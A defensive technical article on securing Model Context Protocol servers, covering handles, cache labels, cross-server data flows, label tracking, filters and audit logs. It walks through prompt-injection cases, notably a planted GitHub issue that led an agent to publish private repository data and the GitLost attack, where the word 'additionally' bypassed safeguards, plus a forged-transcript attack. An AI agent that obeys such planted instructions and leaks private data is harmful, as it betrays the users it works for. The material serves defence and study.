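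Handles create a different risk because they appear in the conversation. Alexander expects them to end up in chat logs, copied text and instructions to other agents. Server C therefore has to check on every call that the form belongs to the user named in the token. Google Docs similarly checks who may open a document, even though its address can appear in anyone's browser history.

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker who reads or plants a handle through prompt injection holds a valid credential. That is true only if the server accepts the handle without checking that it belongs to the user making the call. The check stops other users from using a stolen handle, and it also blocks planted handles. For example, an attacker with an account might start a form and trick caseworker 417's agent into entering a claimant's details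 there, but server C would refuse the entry because the form belongs to the attacker.

The weakness is older than handles. According to Alexander, the official Python kit's session manager looked up sessions by identifier alone, without checking that the same user had created them, so anyone with a login could take over another user's session with a leaked identifier. Operators of servers on earlier MCP versions should therefore tie session identifiers to users too.

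If colleagues need to share a form, the server can store a list of permitted users with it. For open servers, which have no users to check, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of secure randomness. That prevents guessing, but someone who copies the handle from a chat log can still use it.

Few servers have to change much. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which 90% never referred to a session identifier. Only 2.5% used one to look up application data, and 0.5% tied login data to one. An LLM classified the code, so the small percentages are approximate.

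### Public and private cache labels

The July 2026 revision also requires servers to label certain results for caching (keeping a copy to answer later requests). The labels apply to lists of tools, prompts and resources, the contents of resources, and a server's description of itself, but not to the results of tool calls.

Each of these results has a `ttlMs`, its lifetime in milliseconds, and a `cacheScope`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a "private" scope lets a cache reuse the result only for the same authorization context, so a different access token needs a different cache. A "public" scope lets any client or shared gateway give the stored result to any user, even if the original request required a login.

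Suppose that the agency also offers case files as resources and a developer labels them incorrectly:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "contents": [
    { "uri": "case://1182", "text": "Income, health details, bank account..." }
  ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "public"
}
```

Caseworker 417 opens `case://1182` through the agency's gateway, which stores the result for five minutes. Two minutes later, caseworker 502 requests the same resource. The gateway looks up stored results by method and resource address, so it finds a match and returns the file. Server C never receives the second request, so its access check doesn't run and its log lists only caseworker 417.

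A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a client may return an expired copy if it can't reach the server. Changing the label to "private" prevents the leak in any cache that follows the rules. For case files, the agency should also set the lifetime to zero, so that a caseworker who loses access to a case doesn't keep getting a stored copy. Even with the correct label, the server still has to check every request that reaches it, because the label doesn't control access.

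| Result | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| Server A's tool list and published tables | Public |
| Server B's tool list, if it is the same for all staff | Public |
| Server B's documents | Private |
| Server C's tool list, if it varies with the caller's scopes | Private |
| Server C's case files | Private, with a lifetime of zero |

By default, the official Python kit labels everything private, with a lifetime of zero, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. With that kit, the leak can happen only if somebody changes the setting, perhaps to speed up a slow server. A reviewer can search the code for "public" and check each use.

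### Asana's cross-customer exposure

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June, the company discovered a bug that could have shown one customer's information to MCP users at other customers. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that this information could have included projects, teams, tasks and other objects, and that the exposure didn't result from a hack. There is no indication that anyone exploited the bug or viewed another customer's data.

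| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Asana releases the server, apparently with the bug already in it |
| 4 June | Asana finds the bug and takes the server offline |
| 5 June | Its status page announces "maintenance" |
| 16 June | Asana notifies customers, and the status page mentions a bug |
| 17 June | The server is back in operation |

The bug was therefore live for about five weeks. Customers waited another 12 days for an explanation. During that time, the status page, as copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), gave them no reason to check their data, and a customer could have been using summaries that contained another company's plans. Asana later asked customers to review what they had received through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

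Asana's notice didn't explain the technical cause, and the company offered its full report only on request. *NewsBites*, a newsletter from the security training organisation SANS, attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access control. That fits the symptoms, but a shared cache or a token stored under the wrong user would also fit them.

A row policy like server C's, with the customer's ID in place of the caseworker's, would keep a query that doesn't filter by customer from returning other customers' rows, but a cache could still return the wrong customer's results. An operator with many customers therefore needs the customer's ID in every query, stored token, state handle and cache entry.

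The server was an experimental beta that Asana provided "as is". Asana has since replaced it with a second version with fewer tools and scheduled the first to shut down on 11 May 2026. Asana (2026) says it reduced the number because models have difficulty choosing among many tools, not because of the exposure, although a smaller set also leaves fewer access checks to get wrong.

Customers couldn't inspect the separation between accounts, but they could choose which accounts to connect. According to UpGuard, the MCP user's permissions limited the exposure, so a company that connected accounts with access to only a few projects probably had less at risk.

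## Using public and private data in one agent

An agent usually connects to several servers. A caseworker's agent might use server A for statistics, server C for benefit cases and a mail server for letters. Even if each server is in the right tier and checks every call, the agent may send a claimant's health details to a stranger, because the results from all three servers enter the same model context.

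### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, reads text that an outsider can write, and can send information where the outsider can read it. The outsider puts instructions in the text, and the agent follows them, using its normal tools to read the private data and send it out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. An agent that lacks any one of the three abilities can't leak data in this way.

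A server's data class covers only access to private data. A reviewer also has to find out who can write the text that the server returns and who can read what the agent sends through it:

| Server | Can outsiders write what it returns? | Does it reach private data? | Can outsiders read what the agent sends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: published statistics | No, only statisticians | No | Only the statistics office, in its logs |
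| B: internal documents | Sometimes, in pasted emails | Yes | No |
| C: benefit cases | Sometimes, in claimants' statements | Yes | No |
| Mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Server A's text is public but fairly trustworthy, while server B's is private and may contain a stranger's instructions. A mail server has all three abilities on its own. If an agent that already uses server C also connects to a mail server, hidden instructions could make the agent send case records out. The NSA's data zones don't prevent this if one agent connects to servers in two zones.

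An agent can leak private data through channels that are easy to miss. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an agent can hide secrets in public bug reports, proposed code changes and comments. An outbound proxy wouldn't stop this if it has to allow GitHub for the agent's work. A link can also carry private text in its address, and loading the link sends that text to the site's owner.

### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

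On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner published a demonstration in which one official server, GitHub's MCP server, provided all three abilities. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The server lets an agent read issues and files and propose changes, called pull requests.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the set-up. The researchers created a demo account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories with personal information. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's server. The attack then went as follows:

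1. The attacker opened an issue in the Pacman repository. It said that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a chapter about the author, based on all of the author's repositories.
2. The user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the issue and followed its instructions, which included reading the private repositories.
4. The agent put what it had found into a pull request in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

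The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The attacker needed no access to the private repositories and never contacted the MCP server.

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call, so a careful user could have refused the pull request. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow", but they didn't measure how many.

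The server's code had no flaw. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server worked through the user's account, so the agent could reach everything the user could. The leak was possible because the agent could read the private repositories and write to the public one. A token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak, even if the agent had obeyed every instruction in the issue.

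### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub added a scan for secrets in August 2025 (GitHub, 2025) and announced further protections in December (GitHub, 2025). The table compares these protections, and a labelling option added later, with the original attack.

| Change to GitHub's MCP server | Would it have stopped the demonstration? |
|---|---|
| Blocks calls that would put a detected secret, such as a key, in a public repository | No: a salary or a travel plan isn't a key |
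| Removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests | No: the instructions were ordinary visible sentences |
| Lets users enable single tools | Yes, if the user had left out the tools that write |
| Offers Lockdown mode, which hides text by people who can't change the repository's code | Yes, if the user had switched it on |
| Can label results as public or private and trusted or untrusted | Only with a client that enforces the labels |

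The scan for secrets and the removal of hidden text are on by default, but neither would have stopped this attack. Lockdown mode would have, but it would also stop the agent from reading bug reports from the public, which a maintainer may want its help with.

Lockdown mode has also had a flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), a server that handled several users over HTTP used the first user's credentials for everyone's Lockdown checks. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the checks could then give wrong results for other users, so an outsider's text might reach the model.

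### The same leak in July 2026

GitHub launched Agentic Workflows in 2026 to let an agent handle routine repository tasks. In July, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on the feature under the name GitLost. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow Noma tested read new public issues once somebody had assigned them, posted replies, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

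Noma opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment, which nobody had to approve. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that GitHub had safeguards against this, but that adding the word "additionally" to the instructions bypassed them.

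An organisation has to create the dangerous combination of public and private data itself, because according to GitHub's documentation, the agent can read other private repositories only if somebody supplies an extra credential. The documentation also describes a filter for public repositories that, by default, hides content written by people without an established role in the project. Neither InfoQ nor SiliconANGLE reports whether the filter was on in Noma's test.

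According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma said the flaw couldn't be fixed in code. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow instructions, but ordinary code can still block the result from being published. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged five days after the disclosure, lets developers switch off default protections of this kind, which limit data flows from private to public repositories. Workflows in strict mode can't switch them off completely.

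### Experiments with several connected servers

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured how often attacks succeed when an agent uses MCP servers. They ran 847 attack scenarios on five servers: one each for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and a hostile one of their own. For comparison, they gave agents equivalent tools through direct function calls, with the same attack texts and similar delays. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

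The paper's summary says that MCP raises attack success "by 23-41%". These are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest of the three differences. The relative increases are much larger:

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a file or record | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% |
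| Attack that spreads from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 100% |

The overall figures may not be fully comparable, because one attack in the MCP tests, made through servers' requests to the user's model, had no equivalent in the other set-up.

Attacks succeeded more often when the agent was connected to more servers. When the attacker controlled one server, the success rate was 47.8% if that was the only one, 58.4% with two servers in total, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. Reviewing each server separately would not reveal this increase.

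The results don't show how often attacks succeed against current products. The models date from 2024, and the researchers analysed the protocol's first version. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that only a change to the protocol can solve the problem, but that is too strong. An application that connects to several servers can keep their data apart without any change to MCP, and their own experiment tested this:

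| Separation between servers | Attack success | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each flow between servers | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flows between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Full separation prevented most attacks but broke about a third of the tasks that had worked before. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation was much less effective, and attacks still succeeded 47.2% of the time.

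Maloyan and Namiot also propose AttestMCP, an extension that adds signed certificates and approval for flows between servers. They report that it reduces overall attack success to 12.4%. With AttestMCP, attacks between servers succeed 8.7% of the time, the same rate as with full separation. But AttestMCP uses user approval by default, and attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time with user approval. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how many tasks agents could still complete at the lower rate.

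### Five remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents for public and private data | Outsiders' text and private data meeting in one context | Users carry results from one agent to the other |
| Removing one of the three abilities | The whole chain, as long as nobody restores the ability | Every task that needs the missing ability |
| Asking the user before data leaves | Leaks that the user notices | Time, and attention that fades with repetition |
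| Filtering content | Attacks and secrets that the filter recognises | False alarms and constant updates |
| Tracking labels | Flows from private data to people who may not see it | Labels for every tool, and some harmless tasks |

Separate agents suit server C best. The agency can give caseworkers one agent that connects only to server C, and another for web searches and statistics. If a caseworker pastes text from the public agent into the private one, the text may contain hidden instructions, but the private agent has no way to send records out. It could still make a harmful change to a case, so changes to bank accounts need approval. The separation fails if both agents can read and write the same memory or folder.

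Invariant Labs suggests a weaker form of separation, in which an agent may use only one repository per session. This would have stopped the Pacman attack when the agent first tried to open a private repository. It would also prevent a developer from using the agent to update two related projects in one session.

If one agent must do everything, the operator or consumer has to decide which ability to remove. For the Pacman user, it was access to private data, since answering public bug reports doesn't require it. An agent that summarises internal documents should lose the ability to send data out. Keeping out text written by outsiders is harder, because documents that look internal can contain it.

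Asking for approval works better when data is about to leave than on every call, because people stop reading frequent requests. Maloyan and Namiot assume that people read each request carefully, so user approval probably protects less than their 31.7% figure implies. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends that the request show where untrusted text came from and who would gain access to the data. A caseworker can judge "this sends case 1182 to an address outside the agency" more easily than a page of tool-call arguments.

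### The label rule on servers A and C

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. In Microsoft's version, a confidentiality label can list the people who may read an item. If a model uses several items, only people who may read all of them may receive the result. For items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with permitted readers *R*(*x*₁) to *R*(*x*ₙ), the result has the readers

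*R* = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ),

and the agent may send it to a group of recipients *D* only if *D* ⊆ *R*.

Software can't reliably tell which items influenced a model's sentence, so the simplest version of the rule treats everything the model writes as a product of its whole context. This makes the rule hard to evade, because rewording or translating a case record doesn't change its label.

Suppose that caseworker 417's agent can use servers A and C, send letters by email and post on the agency's public website. Everyone may read server A's tables. Only the agency and the claimant may read a case. In one conversation, the rule would produce these decisions:

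| Step | Permitted readers before the step | Recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the North's unemployment rate from server A | Everyone | Statistics office | Allow |
| 2. Open case 1182 on server C | Everyone | Agency | Allow |
| 3. Email claimant 1182 about the case | Agency, claimant 1182 | Claimant 1182 | Allow |
| 4. Get another regional figure from server A | Agency, claimant 1182 | Statistics office | Block |
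| 5. Open case 1204 on server C | Agency, claimant 1182 | Agency | Allow |
| 6. Email claimant 1182 again | Agency | Claimant 1182 | Block |
| 7. Post the number of open cases on the website | Agency | Everyone | Block |

The rule would stop hidden instructions from getting the agent to publish a claimant's health details at step 7. It would also stop the agent from accidentally mixing details of case 1204 into a letter to claimant 1182 at step 6.

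All three blocked steps could be useful work. The regional figure in step 4 might help the caseworker assess a claim, and the number of open cases may be harmless. The caseworker can get the regional figure before opening a case or in a new conversation with an empty context. For step 7, a person would have to approve the release, or the agency could build a reviewed tool that publishes only totals.

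Server A's tool takes only a table, a region and a year, but even these arguments can carry private data. With 40 tables, 10 regions and 20 years, each call has 8,000 possible forms and can convey about 13 bits. An eight-digit bank account number contains about 26.6 bits, so three calls would be enough to encode it. To recover the number, an attacker would need to see the calls in the server's logs. Exempting server A from the rule is therefore reasonable if an honest statistics office runs it, but not if it comes from an unknown publisher.

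Confidentiality labels don't protect the bank account in case 1182 from a harmful change, because `update_case` sends nothing outside the agency. Microsoft uses a second label, for integrity, which marks data as trusted or untrusted. Once the agent has read untrusted data, such as a stranger's email, a rule blocks consequential actions or asks the user to approve them. This would catch the hidden instruction to change an account. It would also interrupt a caseworker who wants the agent to enter a new address from a claimant's genuine letter.

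This works only if the labels are right. GitHub's optional labels treat files and issues from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, text from an outsider is then labeled as trusted. Server B has the same problem, so the company should label its documents as untrusted unless it knows who wrote them.

### Where the rule can run today

To track labels, servers have to label their results, and the client or a gateway has to store the labels and check each call. Microsoft and GitHub built experimental support into the Copilot command-line tool, but it covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers. Microsoft also published a gateway for servers that don't supply labels. To use it, someone has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that assigns labels and choose a policy for each tool.

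*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) reduces this work by giving each tool only a "high" or "low" confidentiality label for reading and another for writing. The gateway blocks the GitHub attack when an agent that has read a public issue tries to open a private repository. Microsoft's rule lets the agent read both and blocks it only from posting the result publicly, so a developer could still use a public bug report to find the fault in private code.

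A single label per tool is also too coarse for a tool that opens both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests splitting such a tool in two or having it report the confidentiality of each result. The gateway also tracks each MCP session, but the July 2026 revision of the protocol removed sessions. A new version of the gateway would need the host application to identify the conversation in some other way.

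### How well label tracking works in tests

Ntousakis's case study covers one attack and gives no success rates. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) provides better evidence on the burden on users. It compared a simple agent that relied on human approval with two agents that tracked labels and asked for approval only when a call broke the policy. All three completed tasks at the same rate, but the simple agent needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many human interventions as the label-tracking agents.

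The security of such an agent comes from the rule, as long as the labels are correct and every call passes through the check. Testing can find mistakes in the labels or the code, but attack success rates can be misleading. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that AgentDojo, a common benchmark for attacks on agents, counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the harmful call but the policy blocks it. Operators should check whether a reported rate counts attempts or completed leaks.

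Blocking a call also changes what an agent does next, and some tests don't measure this. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) replayed 949 combinations of user tasks and attacks through a gateway with fixed rules. One rule allows high-risk actions, such as changing a password, only if the user's own request contains a matching word. For server C, a similar rule would stop `update_case` when the caseworker had only asked for a summary. The replay counted an attack as blocked if the gateway refused at least one of its calls, so it can't show whether a live agent would have reached the same goal another way.

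### How far filters can go

Filters check what an agent reads for suspicious instructions, or what it sends for private data. They have two advantages over labels. A company can put a filter in front of servers that it didn't build, and harmless tasks can continue even when public and private data share a context. In step 4 above, a good filter could detect that a request for a regional unemployment rate contains nothing about the claimant.

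Pattern-based detectors work well for things with a fixed form, such as invisible characters and many access keys. GitHub's secret scanning is useful for this reason, but GitHub warns that it won't stop leaks of other data. A claimant's diagnosis has no fixed form, and a model can reword it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) explains that pattern-based detectors miss reworded information and that tools measuring textual similarity fail on short or restructured outputs. It uses a language model as the checker instead, which can recognise a paraphrase but may make mistakes. The more cautious design in *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point to evidence in the text but not authorise the release of data on its own.

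Instructions are just as hard to recognise. Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors missed the Pacman attack, but it gives no figures and sells a competing product. The GitLost attack is stronger evidence, because the word "additionally" defeated safeguards in a finished product. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how attackers rephrase their instructions or split them across several fields. Maintainers can make the filter stricter, but it then blocks more legitimate text.

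A persistent attacker can get past even a very good filter by trying many times. If the filter catches 99% of malicious issues and each attempt is independent, an attacker who posts 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Staff might notice so many posts and block the account, but an attacker can also test different wordings on a copy of the filter before posting.

A filter may be enough for an agent that reads only public data, because an instruction the filter misses can't expose anything confidential. For an agent with access to server C, the agency should use filters only in addition to separate agents or enforced labels, because a single missed instruction could cause the agent to publish a claimant's records.

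## Keeping audit logs

Suppose a claimant's benefit goes to a stranger's bank account. Server C received the new account number two weeks earlier in a call that used caseworker 417's token, but the caseworker doesn't remember asking for the change. To find out what happened, the agency needs an audit log, a record of each action and who took it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that clients log tool use for audit purposes, but its security requirements for servers don't include logging. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data.

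### What investigators need to know

The table lists the main questions after an incident and what each example server should record to help answer them.

| Question | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the call, and did it succeed? | Time and outcome | Time and outcome | Time and outcome |
| Who asked? | Network address, for a few days | Employee's ID from the token | Caseworker's ID from the token |
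| Through which agent and client? | Name the client gives | Client ID and name | Client ID and name |
| Which version and tool? | Both | Both | Both, with a hash of the tool descriptions |
| With what parameters? | All of them | Search phrase, encrypted | Case number; new values, encrypted |
| What did the server return? | Size of the result | Identifiers of the documents | Case numbers and names of the fields |
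| Who approved it? | Not needed | Not needed | Number of the approval record |

The client's ID and name can help identify the program that made a request, but they aren't proof, because a malicious program can copy them. Token passthrough can also cause the wrong program to be recorded in the data source's log.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that the host, client and server all log each tool choice, its parameters and the prompt behind it. In practice, the host has to record the prompt because the server never receives the user's question. In the bank account case, that record could show whether the caseworker asked for the change or the agent found the instruction in an email.

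The agent's own transcript is weaker evidence. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a forged entry to saved transcripts from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When they resumed the sessions, all three agents loaded the entry as a message from the user. The host application should therefore send its log to a store that the agent can't edit.

### Sample records for servers C and A

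For the disputed change, server C might write this record:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-20T09:17:32.418Z",
  "trace_id": "4c1f0b7e92d84a6fb3d5e8a17c60f294",
  "user": "caseworker-417",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/mcp-client.json",
  "client_name": "Casework Assistant",
  "server_version": "3.4.1",
  "tool": "update_case",
  "tool_list_hash": "40ac...",
  "case_id": "1182",
  "changed_fields": ["bank_account"],
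  "new_account_keyed_hash": "9d02...",
  "encrypted_values": "kQx7...",
  "encryption_key": "2026-11",
  "outcome": "held_for_approval",
  "approval_id": "apr-7731"
}
```

The case system, where the caseworker approves bank account changes, should write a second record under `apr-7731` with the approver, the time and the approved values. If caseworker 417 approved the change out of habit, the two records would show it. If one agent passes work to another, the log should also identify each agent. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of MCP, includes a field for this chain of agents.

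Server A needs much less:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-20T09:16:04.051Z",
  "server_version": "2.1.0",
  "tool": "get_statistic",
  "arguments": { "table": "unemployment_rate", "region": "North", "year": 2025 },
  "outcome": "ok",
  "result_bytes": 41
}
```

The statistics office can keep callers' network addresses in a separate log for a few days to investigate overloads. If one of server A's tools downloads files, the server's records should also include the destination of each request, because the office would need it to detect server-side request forgery (SSRF).

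### The NSA's list and Maryland's minimum

The NSA wants logs of every tool call to include the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. Bhatt sets a lower minimum for all of Maryland's tiers: the time, the tool or action, and the outcome.

Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* shows what a short log can leave out. Its deliberately vulnerable training server writes a short log and a full log of every call. In one example, an agent uses a web-fetching tool to request a temporary administrator token from an internal address. The short log contains only the time, the tool's name, a session identifier and the status "ok", as it would for a harmless download. The full log also contains the address, a marker that it is internal, confirmation that the server didn't forward the caller's own token, and the size and a hash of the response.

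The short log would meet Maryland's minimum, which may be enough for server A's narrow tools. On server C, it wouldn't show which caseworker's token came with the call or which case changed. The NSA's list would cover both, but it doesn't include the server's version or the person who approved the change.

OWASP's *MCP08:2025* adds agent and session identifiers and a summary of the response. The protocol's July 2026 revision removed sessions, so an operator now needs another identifier to connect related calls. The summary also needs care because it may contain sensitive data, such as health details from a benefit case.

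### Protecting logs from tampering

An attacker who takes over server C may try to delete the evidence. The server should therefore send each record to a central store immediately, using an account that can add records but can't read, change or delete them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes hash chains as a further protection. Each record *r*ᵢ gets a hash that also covers the previous record's hash:

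*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. But an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, so the agency should copy the latest hash and the number of records to a separate system every few minutes. The copy would also reveal that someone had deleted records from the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

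A hash chain can't prevent false entries. An attacker who takes control of server C can add them from then on, so investigators should compare the server's log with those of the login service and the case-data service.

Maryland exempts local servers from tamper-resistant logging because, according to the revised card, they have no server-side logging infrastructure. The user, or a malicious server running with the user's rights, can also edit a local log file. Requiring a central log for every small file converter could impose a greater burden than the added protection justifies.

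The exception is too broad for a local server that reads confidential files. Bishop Fox recommends forwarding logs before a malicious server can delete the local copies. On managed laptops, the organisation can forward the logs with a separate program that the server can't stop.

### Following one request through three systems

Caseworker 417's request leaves records with the agent's host application, server C and the case-data service. To connect them, each system can record the same trace identifier. The host creates it and puts it in the `_meta` field of the tool call:

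```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4c1f0b7e92d84a6fb3d5e8a17c60f294-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01"
}
```

The four parts are the format's version, the trace ID, the ID of the sender's step and a set of flags. Server C keeps the trace ID, creates an ID for its own step and sends both to the case-data service:

| System | Its step | Previous step | What its log adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host application | `a1b2...` | None | The caseworker's request and the model's tool call |
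| Server C | `5e77...` | `a1b2...` | The user, tool, parameters and decision |
| Case-data service | `c903...` | `5e77...` | The database account and the rows it read or changed |

An investigator can follow the change from the conversation to the database by searching the three logs for `4c1f...`. *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (Cole, 2025) proposed adding this practice to MCP so that different SDKs would use the same field names, and the July 2026 revision includes it.

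The systems still have to pass the identifier on. Langfuse, which makes a tracing product, says that clients and servers produce separate traces by default. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, version 2 of the Python kit passes the trace on automatically. The Ruby kit preserves the fields, but developers have to connect them to a tracing system themselves, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

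OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, warns that traces often break at background jobs, queues and proxies that remove headers. On server C, the trace could break while a bank account change waits for approval, because the caseworker approves it later in another system. The records in both systems include the approval number, so they can still be linked.

A client can omit a trace ID or reuse an old one, so a trace ID doesn't prove identity, and server C should also give each request its own ID. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of requests to save space, but the audit log needs a record of every call, regardless of the sampling flag at the end of `traceparent`.

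### The end of MCP's own logging

Until the July 2026 revision, MCP had a standard way for servers to send log messages to clients. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) now advises against adopting it in new servers. Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that it duplicated mature tools and added complexity for little value.

This feature was never a good audit log because its messages went to the caller, who could discard them, and the rules forbade including personal information in them. An operator that needs to know which caseworker opened which case has to keep its own records.

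For local servers, MCP recommends writing log messages to standard error, an output channel separate from the one that carries protocol messages. For structured records, it recommends OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces, measurements and logs. Neither produces an audit log automatically, so the operator has to choose which fields to record, protect the stored records and decide how long to keep them.

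According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI and MCP are still in development, so field names may change. Capturing content is optional, so an operator that relies on the default settings may find after an incident that the parameters are missing from the logs.

Model Context Protocol (2026) allows the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 to drop the old logging, so operators still using it should switch to another method before they adopt a revision without it.

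### When the log becomes a second sensitive store

If server C logged every result in full, the log would accumulate copies of claimants' incomes, health details and bank accounts. An attacker who couldn't get past the case database's access rules might find the same data in the log. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, gives the example of a credit card number that spreads from a support ticket through a company's logs. The number is difficult to remove if nobody can change those logs.

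| Method | What investigators can still do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: remove the value before storing the record | See that someone changed the account, but not the number | Filters miss sensitive text in unexpected fields |
| Plain hash: store only a hash of the value | Check whether a known value matches | Anyone with the log can guess common or short values |
| Encrypted fields: keep the key in a separate system | Read the exact value when they need it | A thief with both the log and the key can read everything |
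| Short retention: delete records early | Investigate recent incidents in full | The evidence may be gone before anyone notices the incident |

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests hashing parameters and outputs instead of storing them, to limit the personal data in logs. This works for long, unpredictable text, but an attacker can recover a value with few possibilities, such as a case status of "open" or "closed", by hashing each one and comparing the results. Even an eight-digit bank account number has only 100 million possible values, which an attacker could try in ten seconds at ten million hashes a second.

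A keyed hash prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have the secret key. It also lets the agency notice, without storing the account number in readable form, that two claimants' payments now go to the same account. However, investigators need the actual values to restore the claimant's old account.

For server C, the agency should therefore combine the methods. When a caseworker only reads a case, the agency can log the case number and field names without the contents. For changes, it can encrypt the old and new values with a public key, while a small investigation team holds the private key. Server C can then write these values but can't read them back.

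Using a new encryption key each month also makes deletion easier. When the agency destroys November's private key, nobody can read the encrypted values from November, even in storage that doesn't allow changes. The hash chain stays valid because it covers the encrypted text.

The agency could keep these keys for 90 days and the other fields for a year, unless the law requires different periods. One week would be too short, since Mittwald took eight days to notice its attacker. OWASP gives one year as the minimum under PCI DSS, the payment card security standard. During an investigation, the agency has to suspend deletion of the records and their keys.

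Server B's log needs protection too, because a search for "redundancy plan marketing" can reveal a secret even without the document it found. However, OWASP warns against suppressing log data too broadly out of concern for privacy. If the company removed every search phrase, it couldn't tell whether someone with a stolen token had looked for salaries or only for holiday rules.

### How much storage a log needs

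Suppose that 200 caseworkers each make 50 calls a day, and each record takes 2 KB:

200 × 50 × 2 KB = 20,000 KB = 20 MB a day

Over 365 days, that is about 7.3 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Full results can take much more space. NUILab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits* lists Claude Code's default limit for one MCP result as 25,000 tokens, or roughly 100 KB of English text. The newsletter Claude Code Cheat Sheet reports that servers can now declare results of up to 500,000 characters.

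| What the log keeps for each call | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 KB record | 20 MB | 7.3 GB |
| Record and a 20 KB result | 220 MB | 80 GB |
| Record and a 100 KB result | 1.02 GB | 372 GB |
| Record and a 500 KB result | 5.02 GB | 1.83 TB |

The last two rows assume that every result reaches the limit, so actual totals should be lower. Most organisations can afford to store even 1.83 TB. A stronger reason than cost not to keep full results is that a year's log would contain 3.65 million of them, many containing personal data.

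### Useful alerts

Staff can't read 10,000 records a day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. The NSA recommends sending the logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring system. These alerts would suit the example servers:

| Alert | Server | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Several claimants' payments move to the same new account | C | Fraud, or hidden instructions that reached several agents |
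| One user receives many refusals for other people's cases | C | A stolen token or a manipulated agent |
| One employee's agent opens far more documents than usual | B | Someone copying the collection |
| A result contains text in the form of a password or key | B | A secret in the indexed documents |
| A tool contacts an unapproved internal address | All | SSRF |

Each alert needs a limit that fits normal work. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of server C's calls, staff get 100 false alarms a day and will soon ignore them. The shared bank account is a better signal than a late-night call, although couples may share an account and caseworkers may work late.

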